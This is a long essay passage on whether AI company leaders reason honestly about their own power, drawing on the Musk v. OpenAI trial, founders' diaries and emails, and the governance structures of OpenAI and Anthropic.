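In the same entry, Brockman predicted a "very nasty fight" over any move to a for-profit and wrote that Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting a for-profit without him. OpenAI reads this as a worry about what would happen if Brockman and his colleagues accepted Musk's terms and then broke them. But the dishonesty he describes is hiding what they wanted, which doesn't require breaking a promise. His notes record that they told Musk they wanted to get more results and raise money as a nonprofit. That was probably true, but it left out which structure they preferred. OpenAI says that Musk and his staff already knew. Brockman testified that he never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI’s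 Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*).

Brockman wrote in the same day's notes that "the true answer is that we want him out", and that converting to a B-corp without Musk would be stealing the nonprofit from him and "pretty morally bankrupt". Musk takes this as showing that Brockman knew the plan was wrong, while OpenAI takes it as showing that he had moral qualms. The entry also records Sutskever's feeling that they should not kick Musk out and should try to make the nonprofit work, and they did not remove him. Days later, under the heading "our plan", Brockman wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that maybe they should "flip to a for profit".

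Altman's position is ambiguous too. Less than seven weeks after saying he was enthusiastic about the nonprofit, he told the other two that if they wouldn't be happy with it, they should all work out the B-corp. He said he held his own views weakly and cared much more about keeping the two of them motivated. He may have been accommodating the people he needed, or telling each audience what it wanted to hear.

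OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, 16 months after Brockman's entry. Musk had resigned by then. Altman had sent him a term sheet in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement shortly before its release, and Musk asked only that OpenAI state publicly that he had no financial interest in the new company. Brockman could reasonably have concluded that this was no longer the conversion he had condemned, since Musk had left and OpenAI had told him about it. That conclusion was also very convenient for him. We would learn more from 2018 journal entries about how he reached it than from the famous 2017 entries.

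In March 2018, after Altman had told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an internal message whether OpenAI's big donors knew about them. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could build a "closed, for profit thing on its back". Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019.

### The trial and its outcome

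The trial began in Oakland on April 27, 2026. Musk wanted the court to undo the for-profit structure, remove Altman and Brockman, and send any damages to OpenAI's nonprofit arm instead of to him. Personal greed is therefore a poor explanation of the lawsuit. But Musk also ran a competing AI company, and the exhibits include a February 2025 letter in which a group led by that company offered $97.375 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, an expert witness for Musk, testified that the race to AGI creates enormous financial incentives that can make safety a secondary concern. Under cross-examination, he agreed that the same incentives would apply to Musk if Tesla was developing AGI. Musk had posted in March that Tesla would be one of the companies to make AGI.

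On May 18 the nine jurors took two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the verdict was only advisory, but the judge agreed with it. She dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely, along with the claim against Microsoft, and said that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

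The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission. Musk sued in August 2024, and under a three-year limit his lawsuit was too late if he had discovered the alleged wrong, or should have, before August 2021. He could have missed that deadline whether or not anyone deceived him in 2017. The nonprofit-law professor Sam Brunson told Roytburg before the trial that it was hard to see how OpenAI had defrauded Musk unless it had explicitly promised him never to create a for-profit subsidiary. A ruling on the merits would not have settled whether OpenAI's leaders had deceived themselves either, because people can keep or break an explicit promise with or without self-deception.

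### Gaps in the documents

Both sides published selectively. Musk's filing left out the words that showed him planning a B-corp. OpenAI's December 2024 post prints the "Honest Thoughts" email in full, but the summary above it quotes only from the part addressed to Musk, and nothing about Altman's motives or the authors' equity. Even the longer journal passages that OpenAI published contain cuts. Some of OpenAI's most striking claims, such as that Musk talked about his children controlling AGI, appear in commentary it wrote during the lawsuit, not in the 2017 notes printed beside it.

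The judge's ruling is a neutral summary, but it can also mislead because it attributes someone else's words to Musk. It says that Musk proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". The phrase comes from an email by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla. Musk forwarded the email with the comment that Karpathy was exactly right, so the ruling describes Musk's position correctly.

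Private notes also record thoughts that their writers may have rejected an hour later. In his November 6 entry, Brockman moves between wanting Musk out, thinking it wrong to convert without him, and saying the meeting with him went as well as it could have. A lawyer could use that entry to portray Brockman as a villain or as repentant, and either portrayal would be partly accurate. Brockman testified that there was nothing in the journal he was ashamed of. A court record can make a reflective person look worse than a careless one, because people who never write down their doubts leave nothing for a lawyer to quote.

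The founders also kept some things out of writing. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that he was happy to talk about fundraising and hardware but "would prefer not to put either of those in email". This is ordinary caution about confidential deals, but it means the emails contain the least detail about the subject of the lawsuit. One commenter on the email compilation claimed, from reading other leaks, that powerful people discuss power by phone and rarely weigh ethics. Another called this overstated because Musk and Altman had both read and talked about the dangers of superintelligence before founding OpenAI.

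The public knows this much about OpenAI's founders because one of them sued. Comparable private papers from Google DeepMind or Anthropic about who should control AGI don't appear to be public. The founders of those companies had similar ambitions and similar sums at stake, and some of them may also have asked themselves how to make a billion dollars.

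## How to tell motivated reasoning from honest belief

Outsiders can seldom read a founder's private journal, so they usually have to judge an AI leader's reasoning from public statements and visible choices. These often fit both an innocent explanation and a suspicious one. Some kinds of evidence distinguish the two better than others, but a motive alone is weak evidence of motivated reasoning.

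### What a motive can prove

Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a claim because of where it came from, without asking whether it is true. An umbrella seller who forecasts rain has something to gain, but the forecast may still be right. Anthropic would profit if customers and governments thought it was the most careful AI company, and they might be right to think so.

A speaker's motive affects how much others should rely on their word. If an executive publishes an argument that others can check, readers can judge it without considering who made it. If the executive only offers an assurance, such as "we can be trusted with this model", listeners have to consider how likely the executive would be to say it if it were false. Suppose the executive would give the assurance 95% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it were false. A listener who initially thought it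 was 50% likely to be true should move to about 51%. The motive makes the assurance almost useless as evidence, but it gives the listener no reason to go below 50%.

The charge of motivated reasoning also fits almost anyone with a stake. Founders of Mechanize, a startup that openly works to speed up AI, co-wrote an essay attacking a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In an online argument about AI risk, one reader suspected that money had influenced the founders. Another answered that Yudkowsky and Soares had an income to protect too. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that, according to this reader, pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and would probably lose its donations if they announced that the danger was small.

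Defenders replied that both men could earn as much elsewhere, whereas a Mechanize founder could become a billionaire if the company succeeded. Yudkowsky wrote that he once received a gift of cryptocurrency, partly so that he would have enough savings to be free to change his mind. He added that he had already changed MIRI's mission twice. The first time was in 2001, when he told its main funder, who was backing a rush to build AI, that making AI safe might be a problem in itself.

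One of the Mechanize founders also pointed to a record of arguing against fears about AI since at least 2023, before planning to start the company. The founder thought social circles influence such views far more than money does. A commenter answered that this was good evidence against lying but not against self-deception, because people will give up a lot to keep a consistent story about themselves.

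The two sides had very unequal financial stakes, which is a fair reason to be more suspicious of one than the other. But profiting from a belief doesn't make it false. If it did, both sides would be wrong about whether superintelligence would probably kill everyone, which is impossible because each denies what the other asserts.

### Five tests

Nobody can observe a motive directly, but some facts are more likely if a person weighed the evidence fairly than if a personal stake biased their conclusion.

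The easiest test is whether someone held the belief before they could gain from it. If they did, the gain can't have caused the belief, though it may still explain why they kept it after the evidence changed. Stakes can also be personal rather than financial. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, which gives him a strong reason, apart from his shares, to want AI built quickly.

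Another test is whether people hold themselves to the same standard as their rivals. A chief executive who says a rival's promises need outside inspection should also want inspectors at their own company. An executive who doesn't has probably not given the real reason for wanting the rival inspected. But companies can differ in ways that justify different treatment, for instance if only one of them has broken its promises before.

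When someone's reasons change but the conclusion stays the same, that can be a sign of motivated reasoning. In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman noticed this about Altman's wish to be chief executive. The change can be innocent, since a person may have several good reasons and mention whichever suits the listener, and people should revise their reasons as they learn from evidence. It is more suspicious when someone calls a reason decisive, sees it fail, and remains just as sure of the conclusion. Critics can fail this test as clearly as executives, for example by wanting AI companies shut down one year because AI is useless and the next because it is too powerful.

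People who give something up to act on a belief are probably sincere, because someone who was pretending would have little reason to make the sacrifice. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned in a post that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) reports that the post drew more than 100 million views, so Coxon gained an audience, but probably also gave up equity worth millions of dollars. A sacrifice is evidence against bias only if the person gives up the thing that might bias them, so giving up money is good evidence against greed but much weaker evidence against a desire for control.

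The last test compares private and public statements. It is the best of the five for catching liars but probably the worst for catching motivated reasoners, because they believe what they say. In the experiments on conflicts of interest described earlier, people's private judgments were slanted the same way as their public ones.

A sincere but biased founder will often pass the tests on cost and on private statements, so passing both is weak evidence that the founder is unbiased. Comparing the standards a founder applies to rivals with those they apply to their own company is more useful, because a sincere founder can still fail that test.

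### What AI leaders said in 2026 about their own power

In January 2026, Amodei named AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. He explained, in a passage Axios quotes, that these companies control large data centers, train the most capable models, know best how to use them, and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users. He warned that they could "brainwash" those users and wrote that their governance "deserves a lot of scrutiny". He also described a trap in which AI is "such a glittering prize" that it is very hard for civilization to restrain.

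A month later Amodei told the podcast host Nikhil Kamath that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power was concentrating in the industry, which he said had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident". Angelo's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (2026) also quotes him on the "certain randomness" in who ends up leading such companies.

Luck probably played a large part in who came out ahead, and someone who credits luck is not claiming to have earned the position. But "by accident" describes the concentration of power itself less well, because Anthropic's founders chose to compete at the frontier, raised the money to do so, and expected AI to become extremely powerful. The phrase would also comfort someone who did not want to think they had sought power. A single remark in an interview isn't enough to tell whether it reflects honest belief or motivated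 reasoning.

In April, after someone reportedly threw an incendiary device at his house, Altman wrote a blog post about the fears that AI arouses and his own mistakes. He wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things", referring to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings* that corrupts most people who touch it. He was describing the idea of "being the one to control AGI", not AGI itself, and he used it to explain years of drama between AI companies. According to PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*, he proposed sharing the technology widely, with OpenAI having a voice and a stake but not "all the power".

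Later that month, in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) committed OpenAI to resisting AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few" and wrote that AI labs should not be the only ones to make the key decisions.

### Whether the warnings are hype

Many critics see these statements, and the companies' warnings about human extinction, as advertising. ScheerPost (2026) argues that investors won't value a product at a trillion dollars if it makes life a bit easier but still has kinks, but they could value an invention that might destroy humanity that highly.

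Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon's warning, writing that the odds of extinction within ten years were above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw this as either a communications blunder or calculated "fear marketing", with Anthropic's planned public share sale weeks away.

The technology writer Merchant (2026), in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, sees a long history behind this. The computer scientist John McCarthy said in 1973 that he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" because he needed money for a summer study in 1956. A drier proposal had failed. Merchant argues that the story of a superintelligence that could kill everyone now leaves Anthropic and OpenAI in position to profit most. Merchant's newsletter depends on paying readers, many of whom presumably like to see the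 companies criticized, so the same argument from motive applies to Merchant.

Other critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulators to serve its interests. If people believe that AI is too dangerous for most companies to build, governments may let only a few large companies build it. O'Sullivan instead argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that by talking about catastrophe, AI leaders present themselves as "reluctant guardians", a role that requires huge investment, little regulation and concentrated authority.

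These two accusations are hard to reconcile. According to the capture theory, companies warn about AI to get strict rules that keep competitors out, while O'Sullivan thinks the warnings help them avoid rules. Different companies may want different things, and one company might want strict rules for others and loose ones for itself. But if supporting regulation and opposing it both count as proof that a company is seeking power, no position it takes on regulation could count as evidence that it isn't.

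Alexander (2026) replied to the critics in October with *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, arguing that experts without ties to the large companies are just as worried as those with them. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Most were academics with no company affiliation. Worried researchers may have been more likely to answer, and even academics gain status if their field turns out to be very important, but neither explanation has much to do with an AI company's share price.

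Alexander's other main argument is about timing. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a long debate about how to avert disaster from superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet exist and he had no job in the technology industry, so this is strong evidence that his worry did not start as a sales pitch. The case for Altman is somewhat weaker. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes a February 2015 blog post in which he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", but he suggested a new AI lab to Musk only three months later.

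David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian members of parliament that the public relations theory is "demonstrably false" because the concerns are decades old. He also conceded, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca, that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

If fear of extinction were good marketing, more AI companies would presumably use it. Amazon and Microsoft both sell a great deal of AI, but Amazon's Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI. Amodei says that calling one's own models dangerous is not effective marketing. Anthropic's rapid growth suggests that its warnings did not hurt it much, though customers may have come for the models and ignored the warnings.

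Karpf applies the cost test to Amodei in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), writing that Amodei was very concerned about the dangers but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". The objection has some force, since a public company answers to shareholders who want growth. But delaying the IPO would not by itself have made any model safer, and someone who sincerely believed the replacement argument would want the money.

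OpenAI's founders also discussed the dangers in emails they had no reason to expect would become public. All this is good evidence that several AI leaders sincerely believe AI could be catastrophic. But Alexander goes too far when he calls all the cynical stories "clearly false", because a company can believe a warning and still emphasize it more when it wants something from investors or a legislature.

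Alexander also makes a mistake when he discusses Yann LeCun, one of the three scientists often called the godfathers of AI. The other two, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, now campaign about the danger. When Alexander says that LeCun is not worried, he also mentions that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company. But LeCun dismissed these fears for years before he had that company, although he was working for Facebook's owner at the time. If early statements are evidence that Amodei's alarm is sincere, the same reasoning applies to LeCun's calm.

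### Believing in the danger and trusting oneself with it

Much of this dispute conflates two questions: whether AI leaders sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, and whether they can judge without bias how much control over it they should have. Good evidence on the first question is almost no help in answering the second.

Hubinger's post contains both kinds of belief. The computer scientist Cal Newport quotes him as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and also that Anthropic "is trying its best" but does not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Admitting that there was no plan was awkward for an employee, which makes the admission easier to believe. The claim that Anthropic is trying its best is an employee's opinion of his employer. It may well be right, but the admission does not make it more reliable.

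Some critics object to AI companies' conduct without disputing their executives' sincerity. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects to letting the AI industry police itself. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, takes the executives' estimates of the danger at face value and uses them against the companies. Torres argues that if a fertilizer company announced that its new compound might kill everyone in North America, the authorities would rush to stop it. Torres objects that AI companies are building something they consider this dangerous without asking for anyone's consent. Torres also writes that people "of course" don't want the future the companies have in mind, but this assumption is convenient for Torres's argument, and nobody has asked the public.

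In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport doubts the danger but still objects to how the companies behave. So people who disagree about whether superintelligence is a real threat can still agree that the present companies should not be left to manage it. Alexander responds to the charge of hype, but not to this objection.

Sincere fear of a technology can even make its developers more likely to trust themselves too much. The more dangerous the technology seems, the more important it becomes that careful people lead its development, and most founders consider themselves careful. A founder who thinks humanity's survival depends on keeping control might refuse any offer for it, even one that could persuade someone who only wanted to get rich.

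Few AI leaders say outright that they are fit to control a superintelligence, and Amodei and Altman have said things that suggest the opposite. The belief that needs testing is the narrower one their conduct implies, that their own company should build some of the most capable models and, for now, keep much of the say over how those models are used.

### Testing leaders' trust in themselves

Anthropic's founders can't pass the timing test directly, because nobody could have trusted Anthropic before it existed. The closest substitute is what they thought about control when they had less of it. In 2017, when Amodei worked at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped they could learn to cooperate. He hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that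 Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win, according to a New Yorker passage that Alexander quotes.

Amodei therefore supported coordination nine years before he called for the industry to slow down together, and before Anthropic could gain anything from it. This counts in his favor, but it concerns how companies should treat each other. He can't have believed that Anthropic should be at the front in the meantime before the company existed. Altman's case is less favorable, because his view of who should have control and his personal stake in it appeared together in 2015, when he proposed that he and four others govern the new lab.

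By 2026 Altman was publicly promising to resist the consolidation of power, which is in tension with a private email he sent to OpenAI's board on October 1, 2022. The email came to light through Musk's lawsuit, and the programmer Simon Willison reproduces it. In it, Altman wanted to release a model before Stability, a rival developer, or someone else did. He thought the release would discourage other developers from publishing models of comparable strength. He also wrote that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded".

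A careful company might try to deprive new competitors of money for the public's sake, to limit the number of careless ones, but a company that simply wanted fewer competitors would do the same. Altman may also have changed his mind in the three and a half years between the two statements. The email is still useful evidence because it shows that he counted weaker competition as a benefit when he was explaining a release to the people who were supposed to oversee him.

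OpenAI's stated aim has changed little since 2015, when Altman's draft announcement warned against AI "concentrated in the hands of the few". His 2026 principles use almost the same wording. OpenAI also says that it does not want power "concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals". It now pursues that aim very differently, as a company that sells access to its models rather than a nonprofit that published its research. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) finds the new principles more political than the company's 2018 charter and more concerned with the present, but OpenAI has kept building frontier models under every version.

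That pattern fits rationalization, but it also fits a company that kept its goal and learned that its first method could not pay for the computers. The present method falls short of that goal because giving a billion people access to a model lets them use it, while OpenAI still decides how to train it and whom to cut off. Altman has promised to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change. He cites a past change, when OpenAI was nervous about releasing its GPT-2 model, found the worry misplaced, and adopted gradual release. Outsiders can hold him to that promise by asking whether each new explanation rests on evidence that could have pushed OpenAI toward having less power.

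Amodei did not exempt Anthropic when he listed AI companies as a risk, so he does fairly well at holding Anthropic and its rivals to the same standard. But a warning about the whole industry doesn't put Anthropic at a disadvantage to its rivals. Altman's remark about the ring is similarly general. In a harder version of the test, each leader would write down the safeguards they would demand if the rival they trust least were about to take a decisive lead, then adopt those safeguards at their own company. OpenAI's founders did the first half of this with Musk in 2017, when they refused to rely on his assurance that he did not want absolute control. Altman's statement that OpenAI does not want all the power is the same kind of assurance.

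Anthropic has kept to at least one of its principles despite serious consequences. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that on February 27, 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a threat to the supply chain and barred it, and any business that used its products, from government contracts. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. OpenAI was among the companies that quickly stepped in to do the work Anthropic had refused.

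The refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders meant what they said about those two uses. It is much weaker evidence of how they judge their own fitness to hold power, because refusing kept the decision with the company. Many people would approve of both limits and still be uneasy that a private company set them. The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth and the six-week training delay are also weak tests of the founders' trust in themselves, because neither takes any control away from them.

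A direct test of motivated reasoning would require AI developers to give up control. For example, a company could give an outside body an irrevocable right to block the release of a model, and then comply when the body used it. An unbiased leader might reasonably decline if the only available body was incompetent or controlled by a politician. But that leader should be able to say in advance what kind of body would be acceptable, and should be helping to create one.

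## Checks inside companies: boards, trusts and decision rules

Leaders who can't see their own bias may need colleagues who can overrule them, or rules that make the bias harder to act on. To judge any such check, it helps to ask who can overrule the leaders, who chooses and pays those people, what they could lose by using that power, and whether anyone has ever used it.

### Making people argue against themselves

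The easiest check to adopt gives nobody power over the leaders and only changes how they reason. To test one such check, Babcock and colleagues had 49 pairs of business students negotiate the motorcycle case for points toward their course grade. In 23 of the pairs, both students read a short note after finishing the case file. In it, the researchers explained that disputants don't always think about the weaknesses in their own case and then get a worse ruling than they expected, and asked the students to list the weaknesses in theirs. The other 26 pairs did not receive the note.

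The exercise cut the average gap between the two sides' guesses of the judge's award from $21,783 to $4,676, a gap small enough to be due to chance. It raised the share of pairs that settled from 65% to 96% and roughly halved their legal costs. Individual pairs still disagreed about the award, but the defendant was about as likely as the plaintiff to make the higher guess.

The students wrote their lists after reading the file from their own side's point of view. The 1995 experiment suggested that most of the bias arises during that reading, so the exercise apparently corrected a view they had already formed. This is encouraging for companies, because their leaders usually have a view before anyone asks them to question it.

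Warning people about the bias does much less. In an earlier study, the same researchers told disputants about it, which changed neither their bias nor the settlement rate. The disputants expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune. A training course on motivated reasoning might therefore leave an AI company's staff just as biased and quicker to accuse their critics of bias.

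The note combined a warning with the list, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects, but the warning failed when used alone, which suggests that the list caused most of the effect. Other researchers had also found that people become less overconfident when they write down arguments against their own predictions. Still, the experiment was small, and its participants were students, some of whom may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

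The students also knew that a judge had set a real figure, and they earned a reward for guessing close to it. An executive listing reasons why the company should not control a powerful model has no such figure to aim for. The executive could write down three weak objections, dismiss them, and feel more objective. A company could make this harder by asking a well-informed critic to write a second list and requiring the executive to answer it. Even then, an executive who sees every weakness in the case would be free to go ahead.

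### Pay that doesn't depend on the product

A company can also try to remove the financial stake that causes the bias. In his June 2015 email to Musk, Altman proposed paying the new lab's researchers a competitive salary plus shares in Y Combinator, the startup investor he ran. He wrote that their financial gains would be large but "uncorrelated to what they build", which should remove some of the conflict.

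If a researcher owns $1 million of shares in an AI lab and expects a new model's release to raise their value by 20%, approving the release is worth $200,000 to that researcher. If the same $1 million is spread across hundreds of unrelated startups, the release is worth almost nothing to them. Y Combinator shares would not have completely separated the staff's finances from the lab's success, because some of Y Combinator's startups could profit from the lab's technology. The shares would also have tied the staff to Altman's other organization.

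Musk had agreed to the whole proposal in June, but in November he objected that Y Combinator stock combined with a nonprofit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives". He suggested an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit. The draft job offers two days later still included the stock, along with a salary of $175,000. Musk then proposed a default cash bonus that staff could exchange for stock in Y Combinator or possibly in his rocket company, SpaceX.

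The emails in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* also show how quickly competition put pressure on pay. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI a massive counteroffer. The next day, OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary by $100,000 and asked them to promise to ignore other offers. By February 2016, new recruits could expect $175,000 plus an annual bonus of about $125,000, which depended on a performance review and came in cash or in stock of two outside companies. OpenAI also wanted to hire a researcher whom Google was paying $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year.

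At that point OpenAI had raised its pay but still kept it largely separate from the commercial value of its research. That changed after it created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and gave staff a share of its profits, up to a cap. OpenAI had practical reasons for this, since its rivals paid in stock and it needed investors' money to buy computers. But the people who judged its models now had the kind of stake that Altman had wanted to avoid, and Brockman's stake was eventually worth almost $30 billion.

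A narrower rule would cost much less. A company could pay its researchers in shares but give a fixed salary and no shares to the few people who decide whether a model is safe to release. This would not remove every personal stake in the decision. Feynman kept working on the bomb because he enjoyed the work, and a safety tester on a fixed salary may still want the company to win.

### OpenAI's board and the removal of Altman

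In November 2015 Altman told Musk that OpenAI's bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and that researchers' contracts would mention this. The first directors would be Altman, Musk and Sutskever, and the board would elect two outsiders, so the founders would have chosen everyone who could overrule them.

The nonprofit's board kept control of the for-profit subsidiary after 2019, including the power to dismiss its chief executive. The board's legal duty was to the mission, not to investors, and most directors held no stake in the business. Few companies have given a board so much formal freedom to act against their owners' financial interests.

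In autumn 2023, Sutskever, one of the six directors, sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman. The memo, which he later described in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit, accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. A separate memo criticized Brockman. Sutskever testified that the independent directors had asked for the material and that most of the supporting screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He had not shown the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the problems disappear. The secrecy made sense if Altman really was misleading people, but it also meant that the directors read the memo without a reply from him, which made any errors in it harder to catch.

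On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It gave the staff few details. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Sutskever, who by then regretted his part in the firing, signed it too. Four days after the firing, Altman was set to return. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

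The employees had a large financial reason to sign, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. But they had also been given almost no explanation for the firing, and even someone with no shares could have concluded that the board was wrecking a successful organization. Refusing also became harder once most of their colleagues had signed. The letter doesn't show how much each of these reasons mattered.

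An outside law firm later concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the firing. Two directors who had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back oversaw the review. They had a reason to want the matter closed, and the former directors had a reason to want their decision to look justified. If the finding is right, we can learn little from the episode about whether a board would stop a dangerous model. But the board had clear legal authority and still could not uphold its decision when staff and investors, who had no formal say, opposed it. Their successors know that most of the directors lost their seats because they used that authority.

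### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

OpenAI restructured again in October 2025, turning its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of the company. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

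That last power matters because Altman ordinarily decides whether to release a model, and the committee is there in case he gets it wrong. According to Stokel-Walker, an internal group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But she thought it was hard for people in both roles "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce this problem. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, and Christiano attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

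Directors who own no shares would still have to weigh a loss to the foundation. If halting a release cut the company's value by $20 billion, the foundation's stake would fall by $5.2 billion, money it could otherwise spend on medicine or safety research. A director could sincerely see protecting that money as part of the mission. A body with no stake in the company would not face this choice, though it might know less about the models and have less influence.

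The committee's power is more specific than the old board's. Vetoing one release is also a smaller step than firing a popular chief executive, so employees have less reason to revolt. But outsiders can't easily tell how the committee uses its power because, as Aprill points out, companies don't have to publish much about how they govern themselves. If the committee has ever forced a change that Altman opposed, disclosing it would benefit both the public and OpenAI, since it would be much better evidence of the committee's independence than the legal text.

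### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave a separate trust the power to choose most of its directors. The company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five "financially disinterested" members. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the outside lawyers who drafted the arrangement traced it to the founders' deep commitment to social good. Because the lawyers worked for Anthropic, the trust's actual powers are better evidence than their praise.

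Anthropic's trust can elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. It cannot manage the company or set its strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The trustees could advise against releasing a model they thought too dangerous, but to go further they would have to work through the directors, who could overrule or replace the chief executive. This could work for a long dispute about the company's direction, but it may be too slow for a release planned for the following week. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus that sends such decisions to the board. OpenAI's written rules are clearer on this point.

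The trustees choose their own successors, which protects them from investors and executives. But Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, and Frazier called relying on five people "a gamble of sorts" on their character. As of October 2026, the four trustees were a health-charity executive, a national security expert, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that they look to him like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. A former central banker may be good at resisting pressure but would have to rely on others to learn what a model can do, and many of the people who know best work for Anthropic.

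The trust can lose its board majority through a single vacancy. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so for months the shareholders' directors could have won a vote that split the board along those lines. The trust could have prevented this by filling the seat, and nothing suggests that such a split occurred.

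Outsiders have long doubted how secure the trust's powers are. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post from before the October filing, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or change the trust, and that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. loops found nothing in the company's certificate of incorporation that let shareholders override the trust, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust's own agreement, which was not public. On October 22, four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still described the trust as opaque.

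### What the founders and employees can do

The Information reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes until the company prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share for a firm that the company's seven co-founders own together. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Before the offering, investors with preferred shares elected one of those three.

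The founders' control does not depend on how much of the company they own. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder also holds about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the announced offering price of $83 (Anthropic, 2026). A founder who gives away 80%, as pledged, would keep about $4 billion and the same say over the special share.

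The founders cannot simply outvote the trust, because it alone elects its four directors. But the filing revealed another limit on the trust. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), one of the four is a "designated" director. If the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to an employee vote. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Anthropic can allow this because Nasdaq exempts companies under a single controller from its usual rule that the committee's members be independent. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

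The trust has a majority of four to three, so it would lose that majority if it lost one seat. An employee vote over the designated seat could therefore decide whether the trust keeps its majority in a serious dispute.

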